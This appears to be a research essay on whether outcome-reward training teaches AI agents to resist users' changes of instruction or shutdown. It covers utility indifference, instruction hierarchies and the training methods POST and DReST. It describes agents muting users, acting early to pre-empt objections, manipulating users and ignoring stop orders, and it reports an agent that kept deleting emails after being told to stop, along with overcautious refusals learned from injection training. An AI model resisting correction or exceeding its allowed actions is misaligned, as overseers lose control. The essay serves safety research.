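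A lot of current training seems to be like this. According to *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), developers still mostly train and test language models on single messages that specify the whole task. Some developers use simulated users, which are language models that play the user's part during training, but the user's goal can stay the same throughout these longer conversations. *IntentRL* (2026) trains agents to ask about a research request before starting work, and its simulated user answers from a fixed list of intentions. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) generates one intention per conversation. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) varies how much of the user's reply reaches the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a progression from cooperative simulated users to vague and emotional ones.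 A vague user is harder to understand but may want the same thing throughout.

Researchers can treat a change of goal as a fault in the simulation. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) includes it among several faults deliberately introduced into a simulated user. The altered user first asks for a court petition, as the real user did, then steers the agent towards a case-analysis report.

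### When the score still checks for a flight

If a simulated user drifted like this by accident and the program kept checking for the petition, the reward would no longer match the instruction. The same would happen if a developer added changes of mind to the flight task but forgot to update the check.

Suppose the train message arrives in all eight rollouts of a group. Four switch to the train and score 0, and four carry on and get the flight. GRPO gives the first four an advantage of −1 and the others +1, which trains the agent to ignore the user.

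In this set-up, an agent that ignores the message scores 0.9 whether or not it arrives, so it has no reward incentive to prevent it. Only an agent that still sometimes obeys gains from muting the user. If it obeys half the time, the message cuts its average score from 0.9 to 0.45. Training could therefore reinforce muting early on, and nothing in the reward would remove the habit once the agent had learned to ignore messages.

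### When the score follows the user

If the program checks for the latest request, the agent learns to follow it, but every new goal then needs its own check. Tack and colleagues avoid writing new checks by taking a task that already has a checking program, making it the user's final request, and inventing a history that leads up to it. For example, if the original task is to find a restaurant in Brooklyn, the simulated user might first ask for one in New York and then correct the location. The original program can still score the result.

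In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) do something similar for tasks on websites. A language model rewrites each task as an initial request and a later message that adds, corrects or withdraws a detail. Both groups built their tasks for testing, but the same method would work for training.

How strongly such a score teaches an agent to obey a changed instruction depends on the kind of change. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, most models almost never satisfied a corrected request if they didn't receive the correction, so an agent that ignored a correction would earn almost no reward. They did much better when the message they missed withdrew a detail, presumably because a result that meets the stricter request often meets the looser one too. An outcome reward would teach agents to follow withdrawals only weakly, since they would often get full marks while ignoring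 them.

These changes are also milder than replacing a flight with a train. Zou and colleagues' messages don't invalidate the work already done, and any new task that Tack and colleagues' users move to develops from the previous one.

### A remaining reason to head off the message

An agent that has learned to obey may still be better off if the user never writes. If the message arrives in 30% of episodes and the agent always obeys it, its average score is

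0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

Without the message, the expected reward would be 0.9, so an action that reliably prevents the message is worth up to 0.09. This is the left side of the precommitment inequality, q(K − S) > c, with q = 0.3, K = 0.9 and S = 0.6.

The action needn't look like resistance. Suppose the user looks in at step six, and the agent can buy the ticket at step five by skipping a check, which lowers its chance of getting the right flight to 85%. Buying early ends the episode before the user can object, so the agent's average score is 0.85, compared with 0.81 for waiting. But 30% of users would have asked for a train at step six. Judged by what users would have wanted then, buying early succeeds about 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.85), while waiting succeeds 81% of the time.

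Some ways of preventing the message are welcome. For example, the agent could ask at step one whether a train would do. If the users who prefer the train said so then, and the extra time raised the agent's success with trains to 90%, its average score would also be 0.9. Soares and colleagues make the same point about shutdown buttons. An action that makes a press less likely may be manipulative, or it may just be careful work that reassures the programmers. The agent gains the same 0.09 from asking the question as from using the mute button, and it may gain more from the mute button if the question uses up a step.

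Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent with a shutdown button. If the reward after a press is too low, the agent will give up some reward to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to cause one. In the flight task, buying early gives a higher expected score whenever the average score after a switch is below about 0.73. If trains were so easy to book that the agent succeeded 98% of the time, it would score highest by getting every user to switch, and might exaggerate the queues at the airport. Both incentives disappear only if the expected reward is the same with or without the change, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Thornley argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome or the other.

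In practice, a change of goal probably tends to lower the score. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of Tack and colleagues' mathematics problems when it received each one in full, but 80.5% when the request changed over six further messages. A gain of 0.09 is also large enough for training to pick up. If one rollout in ten prevents the message, the difference reaches twice its standard error after about 530 rollouts, roughly the number DeepSeek used in one training step for R1-Zero. However, real training spreads its rollouts over many different tasks.

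### Paying the agent for the change

The obvious fix is to compensate the agent with a bonus of 0.3 whenever its goal changes. It would then average 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 after a change, the same as without one. It would still have a reason to book the train, because it would score 1.3 with a train ticket and 0.3 without.

This is *utility indifference*, which Armstrong described in a 2010 paper of the same name, using the example of an AI that its operators could blow up. Such an AI would normally try to take control of the detonator, but it has no reason to if its utility function assigns the same value to being blown up as to carrying on. Armstrong preferred to tie the explosion to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. A user's change of mind is harder to handle because the agent can influence it.

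Soares and colleagues' version therefore recalculates the bonus for each action the agent might take beforehand:

bonus = expected score if no change comes − expected score after a change

They prove that, until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed nobody would. In the flight task, the agent would neither try to block the message nor prepare for it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply a bonus of this kind to an agent whose reward function changes partway through an episode. Their example is a robot at a concert that first hands out wristbands to adults and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks its wristband decisions 1% of the time, and the robot loses a point if the check finds a mistake. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Giving wristbands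 only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50 per guest, while giving them to everybody earns 0.99, so the robot gives them to everybody. The bonus cancels whatever the robot gains in its second job by cheating in its first, so it goes back to judging people's ages.

The method has serious defects, though. The best known is that it gives the agent no reason to keep the channel for changes working. Suppose the agent can hand the booking to a helper program that never reads the user's messages but gets the right flight 91% of the time. If the user asks for a train, the helper scores 0, but the bonus rises to 0.91 to make up for it. The agent averages 0.91 with the helper and 0.90 without it, so it chooses the helper. Without the bonus, it would average 0.64 with the helper and 0.81 without it, so it would keep the channel open. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent won't give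 up any utility, however little, to make sure the systems it builds obey a shutdown command.

A flat bonus of 0.3 would avoid this particular problem, since the helper would then average only 0.73. But the bonus would soon be too large as the agent improved. If the agent succeeded with 80% of late switches, it would average 1.1 after a change and 0.9 without one, which would give it an incentive to get users to change their minds.

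Another defect is that the agent can gain by what Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5 if it just watches. It can instead build a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10, and the bonus gives the agent the same 10 if the button is pressed, so it expects 10 either way. A flight agent could do the same by arranging for the user to get an advertisement for trains whenever the flight sells out.

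How the bonus is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version in which the bonus matches the reward the agent could still expect when it reaches the point where someone can press the button. If reading the user's messages uses steps and lowers the chance of a flight to 80%, this bonus compensates the agent only up to 0.8, while it can still get 0.9 by never reading them.

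Armstrong and O'Rourke add that their correction isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest shrinking part of it slightly so that deleting it would lower the agent's expected reward. Holtman deals with a related problem by assuming that the agent breaks ties in favour of actions that leave its reward function unchanged. These concerns apply to agents that contain their reward function. In GRPO, a bonus would affect the agent only through the training updates, so the trained agent would have habits that the bonus had helped to form but no bonus to delete.

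*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews a partial repair called *causal indifference*. The agent evaluates its plans as if someone outside its influence had set the instruction. In the flight task, the agent weights the flight by 0.7 and the train by 0.3, whatever it does to the real probabilities. It gains nothing by blocking the message, and it avoids the deaf helper because the train still counts for 0.3. But it also has no reason to inform the user properly, for example by mentioning that the train is now faster. The paper concludes that no existing algorithm gave a system a reason to accept correction across all the plausible toy examples.

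A training program can produce much the same weighting by delivering the message whatever the agent does. In Tack and colleagues' coding tests, the program intercepts each submission and sends the next user message until none are left, so the agent can't avoid a message by finishing early. Zou and colleagues replay a recorded run up to 60% of its length and then insert the message. Training on such episodes would teach an agent to obey the message without rewarding it for preventing the user from sending one. But the agent would never have a channel it could block, so its behaviour with one would again depend on generalisation.

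### Who may change the task

Sometimes developers want the score to stay fixed when a new instruction arrives. Suppose a ticket reseller plants the sentence about preferring a train on a web page that the agent opens at step six. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads. The agent should ignore it and book the flight. Developers teach this by continuing to check that it booked a flight, although the same check would teach the agent to disregard its user if the user had asked for the train.

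So training has to teach the agent who may redirect it. Anthropic lists itself, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users as the "principals" whose instructions its Claude models should weigh. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Web pages and other tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. A later message overrides an earlier one of the same rank, so the user's message about the train replaces the original request, while the same sentence on a web page would not.

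Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn a ranking of this kind into a training set at OpenAI. They go through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest, keeping a set B of acceptable responses. If source i allows only the responses in C_i, then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if some response satisfies both, and otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

An instruction therefore has no effect if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Read literally, the rule would still let a web page *add* to a task. For example, a page could contain an instruction to send a copy of the ticket to another address, which the agent could follow while still booking the flight. The *Model Spec* is stricter because it gives the page no authority.

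Each task in the set has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a program that checks whether the response complies. Guo and colleagues write both in advance. During training, another language model writes a message that conflicts with the instruction, tests it on the current version of the model and revises it to make it more effective. The checking program stays the same whatever the message says. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. To keep the model from refusing everything that looks suspicious, refusals of these requests count as failures.

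After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. It stopped refusing harmless requests on tasks like those in the training set, but did no better on a similar test from another source. Its general chat responses became slightly less competitive.

The conflicting messages in these tasks always come from a lower-ranking source. If they also always came later in the conversation, a model could get a perfect score by sticking to the first instruction it saw, and would then ignore a user who changed their mind. A model could also learn to rely on wording. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds some of its examples with fake system notices that the model's instructions have changed. A model trained on these should learn to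 check where a notice comes from, but it might learn to distrust all such notices, including real ones. Training sets would need to pair each example with one in which the same words come from someone entitled to say them.

Some evidence suggests that agents do overlearn this lesson. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to resist prompt injections also stopped acting on legitimate guidance in tool outputs. In one example, the original model fetched a verification code and finished changing a password. The defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had been told to complete the task without help. Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to training that constantly pushes the model away from instructions in tool outputs and rarely rewards it for following useful ones.

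Their remedy is to generate tasks that can't be finished without such guidance, and then to train the model to respond to a page with a planted instruction as the original model responded to the same page without it. With one Gemma model, this cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by one percentage point. An earlier method was just as robust but lowered performance by seven points. These experiments concern tool outputs, so they don't show that the same training makes agents ignore their users. But a one-sided training signal about user messages could plausibly do similar damage.

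Sometimes the agent can't tell who wrote an instruction, as when a user pastes in an email that contains one. The *Model Spec* tells the model to ask the user before doing anything with serious consequences. An outcome reward that checks only for a ticket gives no credit for asking, and asking uses up a step.

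## How trained agents respond to a changed task

An experiment that tested the same model before and after GRPO training gives the most direct evidence on whether outcome rewards make agents persist with an old task. After training, the model more often repeated an action that suited its old task, even though the researchers had replaced that task. The increase was large in one environment and small in another, and models trained without any reward also showed an increase.

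### Replacing the task but keeping the history

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu and colleagues stopped recorded episodes partway through and changed the agent's task. They used ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores, ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple science experiments, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They replaced the task description everywhere it appeared in the prompt but kept the history, the current observation and the available actions the same. They chose each new task so that the next recorded action would be wrong for it. For example, if the recorded action selects a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one.

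They then sampled five responses for each of 458 such cases and calculated *action persistence*:

action persistence = responses that repeat the old action / all responses

They also ran the environment to check that the agent could still complete the new task from that point. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate recorded actions and receives no reward.

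| Environment | Before training | After 200 GRPO updates | After 800 supervised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

The two kinds of training used different data and batch sizes, so we can't tell from the table which is worse. But outcome rewards clearly aren't the only cause of persistence. Liu and colleagues gave supervised training to seven models in each of the three environments, and persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations, falling only for Qwen3-4B in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it rose from 2.6% to 42.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B.

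The increase fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to rely on context. An agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a drawer has nearly always been told to put a phone in a drawer. GRPO does little to discourage this reliance on context, because it never compares the same history under two different tasks.

Some of the increase in persistence may come from learning the answer format. A response with no readable action counts as not repeating the old one, so a model that learns the format can score higher on persistence without becoming less sensitive to the task. An untrained model may also rarely choose the recorded action, even when it is the right one.

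The measure also covers only the next action, and some mistakes can be reversed later. An agent can take a phone back out of the wrong drawer, though it can't undo a purchase. And an agent that doesn't repeat the old action hasn't necessarily turned to the new task. Liu and colleagues also counted how often a Qwen3-8B model trained on all three environments together took one particular action that they had verified as a good next step for the new task. It did so in 78% of WebShop responses but only 13% of ALFWorld responses, although other actions might have been just as good. Training on all three environments didn't prevent the rise in persistence either.

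When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that each began by restating the task, persistence still rose as training went on. In one case the model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in the drawer. An agent's acknowledgement of a new instruction is therefore weak evidence that the agent will follow the instruction.

### Acting without a task

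Liu and colleagues also measured *attention*, the weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces a new one. They tracked the average weight on each token of the task description, using the same 500 prompts and responses per environment throughout training. This weight generally fell during supervised training, while the weight on the current observation rose. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern after GRPO.

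This fits the idea that the models learned to rely on context, but it doesn't prove it. Later tokens can carry information about the task, so a model can use that information without attending directly to the task description.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler test to measure how often agents act from context alone. They replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and told five finished models that they could ask the user a question instead of acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81% of responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the next step was obvious from the history, and 28.9% of the time when it had yet to choose something, such as an object or a destination.

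In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the user's goal, then inferred that the user probably wanted grey curtains because it had just clicked on grey. It bought them. An agent's earlier actions were usually a response to the user's wishes, so it is often sensible to treat them as evidence of those wishes, but after a redirection that evidence is out of date.

### Training on altered tasks

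Liu and colleagues' remedy is to show the model during training that the same history can call for different actions. In the supervised version, they pair each training example with a similarly worded task and measure how improbable the recorded response is under each. Let L be the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens. The ratio

ρ = L under the altered task / L under the original task

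is high if the response suits the original task much better than the altered one. To keep the model from losing this sensitivity, they add a penalty whenever the ratio falls below its value at the start of training:

penalty = max(0, log ρ at the start − log ρ now)

With this penalty, Qwen3-8B's average success on types of task it hadn't trained on rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. The altered task had to be similar to the original for the penalty to help. In ScienceWorld, success was 25.4% without the penalty, 32.3% with similar tasks, and 24.7% with randomly chosen ones. A random task may be so unrelated that the response is already improbable under it, which leaves the model little to learn.

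For GRPO, they instead took about 30% of the responses with a negative advantage, copied each one, replaced the original task with a similar one in the copy, and trained on the copy with the same negative advantage.

| Environment | Persistence with ordinary GRPO | Persistence with altered tasks | Success with ordinary GRPO | Success with altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 12.6% | 8.6% | 46.7% | 59.4% |
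| ScienceWorld | 2.6% | 1.1% | 22.3% | 26.7% |
| WebShop | 34.8% | 28.4% | 70.4% | 74.5% |

The success rates are again for kinds of task the model hadn't trained on. Since persistence fell while success rose, the persistence that ordinary GRPO produces isn't just a by-product of competence. But altered tasks removed only about a third of the increase in persistence in ALFWorld and a quarter in WebShop. It is also less clear why this version works, because when a response fails at one task, the method also discourages it for the similar task, where it might have been right.

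Developers have a reason to try such training even if they care only about performance. It is less certain that it would make agents accept redirection, because in these tests nobody tells the agent that the task has changed. The prompt reads as if the user had asked for the new task from the beginning and the agent had started on the wrong one. A real user who changed their mind would usually say so in a new message at the end of the history, where it is harder to overlook.

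### Updates while a model is reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) told reasoning models when the task changed. They altered a detail in a mathematics or programming problem and gave a model the altered version. Partway through the model's reasoning, they inserted a correction that restored the original problem, so they could use the original answer key. They had told the model to expect such updates in its system prompt, which contains its standing instructions.

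Late corrections lowered performance the most, by up to 60%. When the correction came 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the errors involved what Wu and colleagues call *self-doubt*, in which the model questions the correction and continues with the old version. The open model GPT-OSS-20B rarely did this. In an example from another model, the correction changed the range of a score from 0–y to 1–y. The model noticed that the two ranges conflicted, reread the original problem and began switching between the ranges.

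The models may have had some reason to doubt the correction. Wu and colleagues inserted it into the model's own reasoning, where users don't normally write, and developers train models to treat instructions from doubtful sources with caution. The models did better when the correction arrived as a proper user message than when it was simply inserted into their reasoning.

The models did better still when Wu and colleagues followed the insertion with a sentence, written in the model's voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This fixed the failure on the two easier sets of mathematics problems, but only partly on competition mathematics and programming. So accepting the correction was usually enough for the models to solve the easier problems, but not the harder ones. The sentence is more useful as a diagnosis than as a safeguard, because it doesn't verify anything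 and someone who could plant a false update could plant the same sentence after it.

Wu and colleagues also told models to stop reasoning or to hurry up. On hard problems, stopping the reasoning early led some models to write final answers up to ten times as long as usual, because they kept reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, they sometimes reasoned in code comments. Habit is a simpler explanation than evasion of the stop order, since these models have learned to write out their reasoning before committing to an answer.

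The way models respond to requests to hurry is also evidence against evasion. When asked to speed up, they sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 30% on the harder tasks. A model trying to protect its unfinished work would be unlikely to abandon it.

These were mathematics and programming problems with a single prompt, so the models had no earlier actions to undo. On a website, an agent may already have filled in forms or changed settings by the time the user changes the task.

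### New requests on the web

Zou and colleagues tested this case on six models with their benchmark, InterruptBench, which has 165 web tasks and three kinds of later message. They measured success by the number of actions the agent had taken since the message.

Most agents that adapted to the new request did so within ten actions, and another 20 seldom helped those that hadn't. When the message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 finished about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 33% to 38% over the same range, and the three open models reached between 23% and 30% after 30 actions.

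The messages rarely made an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Zou and colleagues compared these runs with runs in which the message never came. Opus succeeded on 70 more tasks because of the message and failed on only one because of it. However, both sets of runs began with an incomplete request. Without a third set in which the agent received the whole request at the start, like the one in Tack and colleagues' mathematics tests, it is impossible to tell how many of the remaining failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the tasks.

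An agent can accept a new request but fail to carry it out because it doesn't change settings left over from the old one. In one failed run, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, then specified a different starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the old route. In a successful run, the agent changed the form and had the map calculate the routes again.

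Zou and colleagues also sent agents up to three messages in a row. Most models did better with each message because it supplied information they needed. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three. The researchers interpret this as later messages interfering with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task out of 165.

### Switching goals in a simulated fund

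Traces of an old goal are easier to measure in a stock portfolio. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated fund to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. The two goals call for different stocks, so the agent's trades show which one it is pursuing. In the goal-switching test, the agent was to maximise profit until a set condition was met, such as the fund reaching a certain size, and then sell its high-emission stocks and minimise emissions.

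All four models drifted more from the second goal after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy new ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that the agents were imitating their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

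The agents' instructions described both phases from the start, so nobody redirected them. An agent that kept pursuing profit was failing to carry out its original plan. This kind of inertia is therefore a failure of dynamic consistency, and an agent better at keeping its plans would have switched on time.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in the same simulation, with emissions as the first goal and profit as the second. The models consistently recognised when to switch goals, and most then drifted little, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted less well. The models did worse when they took over a portfolio and its history from GPT-4o mini. After a first phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently matched the whole portfolio to the new goal within ten steps. The others typically invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

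Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. In a related test, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the system prompt included an explicit statement that its budget covered the stocks it already held.

In another test, Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first.

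As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model was not told that its goal had changed. Its system prompt called for one goal, but its context also held a long record of its own work towards the opposite one. The simulation also included messages opposing whichever goal was current, so after the edit the agent was under pressure to return to profit. Failure to switch under these conditions is weak evidence of what the model would do if its operator plainly told it to stop pursuing profit.

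### Too much commitment to a fishing net

An agent can also stay with a goal for too long when nobody else is involved. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapts a fishing game from a psychology experiment on people's reluctance to abandon a goal. The player has 300 rounds to fill as many nets as possible. Each round offers some quantity of crab, octopus and fish, and the player picks one. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind throws away everything in it.

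Suppose a net that holds 33 animals contains 20 crabs, and the player is now offered 2 crabs or 8 fish per round. If the offers stay the same, filling the rest of the net with crabs takes seven more rounds, while emptying it and filling it with fish takes five, so the player should throw the crabs away.

Molinaro and colleagues estimated an *indifference point* for each player, which is how much better switching had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player's indifference point is zero, and a higher one means the player persists too much.

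| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left its first choice of animal in only ten of 40 runs, and only once in each of those, which was too few switches to calculate a value. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, switched too readily and filled far fewer nets than people did. Qwen3 persisted about as much as people did but chose worse alternatives when it switched.

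In this game, switching animals changes the plan but not the goal, which is always to fill nets. An agent scores lower if it persists too much or too little. An outcome reward for filled nets would therefore push a model like Sonnet towards switching more often, if some of its rollouts included a well-timed switch.

Sonnet's behaviour here resembles its failure to notice the edited system prompt in the trading simulation. But when a web user sent it an explicit message with a new detail, it completed 55 tasks that it would otherwise have failed, with only four new failures. The tests differ in many ways, but a model that is slow to change course by itself can evidently still respond when told what has changed.

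### The agent that kept deleting email

A widely reported case from February 2026 looks more like resistance. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected her email to an OpenClaw agent that could run commands on her computer. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, but it started deleting emails without waiting. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which she asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then tells it to stop three times in the next three minutes. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out the inbox. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue told the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the machine.

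Yue's explanation, which Willison quotes, is that the agent had lost her instruction to wait. The setup had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives the same account. Other instructions may have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed one.

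A lost instruction explains why the agent began deleting without approval, but not why the later messages failed to stop it. The harness might have held those messages back until the agent finished its current run, or the model might have read them and carried on. Changing the model's training could help only if the model had read them. The agent later admitted to Yue that it had violated her instruction, but this is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can write such an admission just by reading the record of what happened.

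Whatever the cause, Yue could stop the agent because she had access to the machine it was running on. A stop button that works only if the model reads a message and obeys it is much less reliable than one that ends the process.

### Inertia and prevention

All this evidence shows agents continuing old work because of habit, confusion or a missing instruction, not agents that have learned to prevent a change. In the experiments where the change came from outside, the researchers edited the prompt or inserted a message at a point they chose, and the agent could not have stopped them. The email agent could run commands on the computer, but Yue said that it kept deleting emails, not that it tried to block her messages.

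Inertia and prevention are different behaviors, not degrees of the same one. In the flight task, an agent could gain from muting the user only if it would otherwise obey new requests. High action persistence is therefore poor evidence of prevention, and an agent with zero persistence might still have learned prevention.

Only Liu and colleagues' experiment measures how outcome training affects an agent's response to a changed task, and it used one small model. The other tests compare finished models whose training differed in many ways, so they can't show whether outcome rewards made the models more or less willing to change course.

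A test for learned prevention would need to give the agent a way to prevent the change and measure how often it does so before and after training. In the flight task, the agent could have a button that mutes the user. Pressing it would use up a step and do nothing else to help with the booking. In half of the test episodes, the instructions would say that the user may write at step six, and in the other half that no further messages can arrive. The quantity of interest is

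prevention effect = (M₁ − M₀) after training − (M₁ − M₀) before training

where M₁ is the share of episodes in which the agent mutes the user when a message is possible, and M₀ is the share when it isn't. Subtracting M₀ removes muting that has nothing to do with the message, such as random button presses. Subtracting the earlier difference removes any tendency the model had before training. If the agent muted in 5% of episodes after training when a message was possible, and in 2% in the other three conditions, the effect would reach twice its standard error with about 470 episodes per condition.

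The researchers would then train three copies of the same model. Users would change their minds while working with the first two. The program would still check for a flight when scoring the first copy, but would check for the latest request when scoring the second. The third copy's users would never change their request. If muting increased only in copies whose users changed their minds, the agents would have learned it because those changes reduced their reward. An increase in the third copy would be more worrying, because it would mean that training on long, uninterrupted tasks can produce prevention by itself, as the argument from plan-keeping to resistance implies.

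A negative result would mean little if the model never pressed the button during training. Researchers could first train the model on a few examples of muting, much as Gandhi and colleagues did with backtracking, but the test would then show only whether the reward preserves the habit, not whether it would arise without those examples.

The agent should also be able to ask at step one whether the user would accept a train. Asking early is a welcome way to avoid a late change, and this option would let the researchers distinguish it from muting. The researchers should also test the trained agents with a different control, such as a monitor that can block payments. An agent that interferes with the monitor too has learned more than how to use one button. Some experiments already test whether agents will give something up to influence their own shutdown. Adding measurements before and after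 training would show whether outcome rewards are responsible.

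## Training methods that weaken the pressure

An agent has a reason to prevent a stop order only if it prefers an episode without the stop to one with it. Thornley proposes training agents that don't rank such episodes, an idea he calls *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and its length is the number of steps before someone shuts the agent down. A POST agent can prefer a ten-step episode that ends with a ticket to a ten-step episode that ends without one. But it has no preference between a ten-step episode and a six-step one, however good or bad either is.

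Here, an agent "prefers" one option to another if it reliably picks that option, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Thornley argues that this randomness would not make a POST agent resist shutdown half the time, because real decisions rarely fix when a shutdown comes and usually only change the odds, as in this example.

| | Score if stopped early | Score if stopped late | Chance of a late stop | Expected score |
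|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the controls alone | 2 | 10 | 20% | 3.6 |
| Pay 1 to interfere | 1 | 9 | 80% | 7.4 |

An agent that maximises its expected score interferes with the controls, but a POST agent leaves them alone. It compares early shutdowns only with early ones and late only with late, and leaving the controls alone is better in both comparisons. This conclusion also assumes that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream they get won't bribe the seller for a particular one. Thornley calls an agent *neutral* if it never gives anything up to change its shutdown time.

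The monitoring program stops half of the flight agent's payments. If the agent mutes the monitor first, its best possible success rate falls from 100% to 95%. A neutral agent compares these two rates for the episodes in which nobody stops it and sees no difference between the options in the other episodes, so it leaves the monitor alone. Q-learning gave the same result, but developers can also train for neutrality with methods that adjust the policy directly, such as GRPO.

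### A reward for varying the length

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train POST agents with a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small task many times in a row and can't see or remember what it did in earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

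Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in an episode of the chosen length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so repeating a length too often lowers the reward.

In one of their grids, the agent has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button that delays shutdown by one step, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. Dividing by m makes either coin worth 1 in the first round. With λ at 0.9, the agent's reward in the second round is about 0.95 if it repeats the length it chose in the first round and 1.05 if it switches.

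| Strategy | Expected total over two rounds |
|---|---|
| The same length both times | 1.949 |
| Either length at random, with equal chances | 2.001 |
| One length, then the other | 2.054 |

Alternating between lengths would earn the most reward, but the agent can't tell which round it is in, so the best it can do is choose at random. Over two rounds, this earns only slightly more than always choosing the same length. Over the 32 rounds that Cullen and colleagues' agents play, it earns about 32.7, compared with about 15.9. Thornley and other colleagues had earlier proved that any policy that maximises this reward chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

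### What the training changed

Cullen and colleagues first trained small networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability of length l. An even choice between two lengths scores 1, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. DReST agents scored about 0.75 with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another, roughly what an agent would score if it split its choices 79 to 21. They also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 74% against 67% and 64%, possibly because random choices kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

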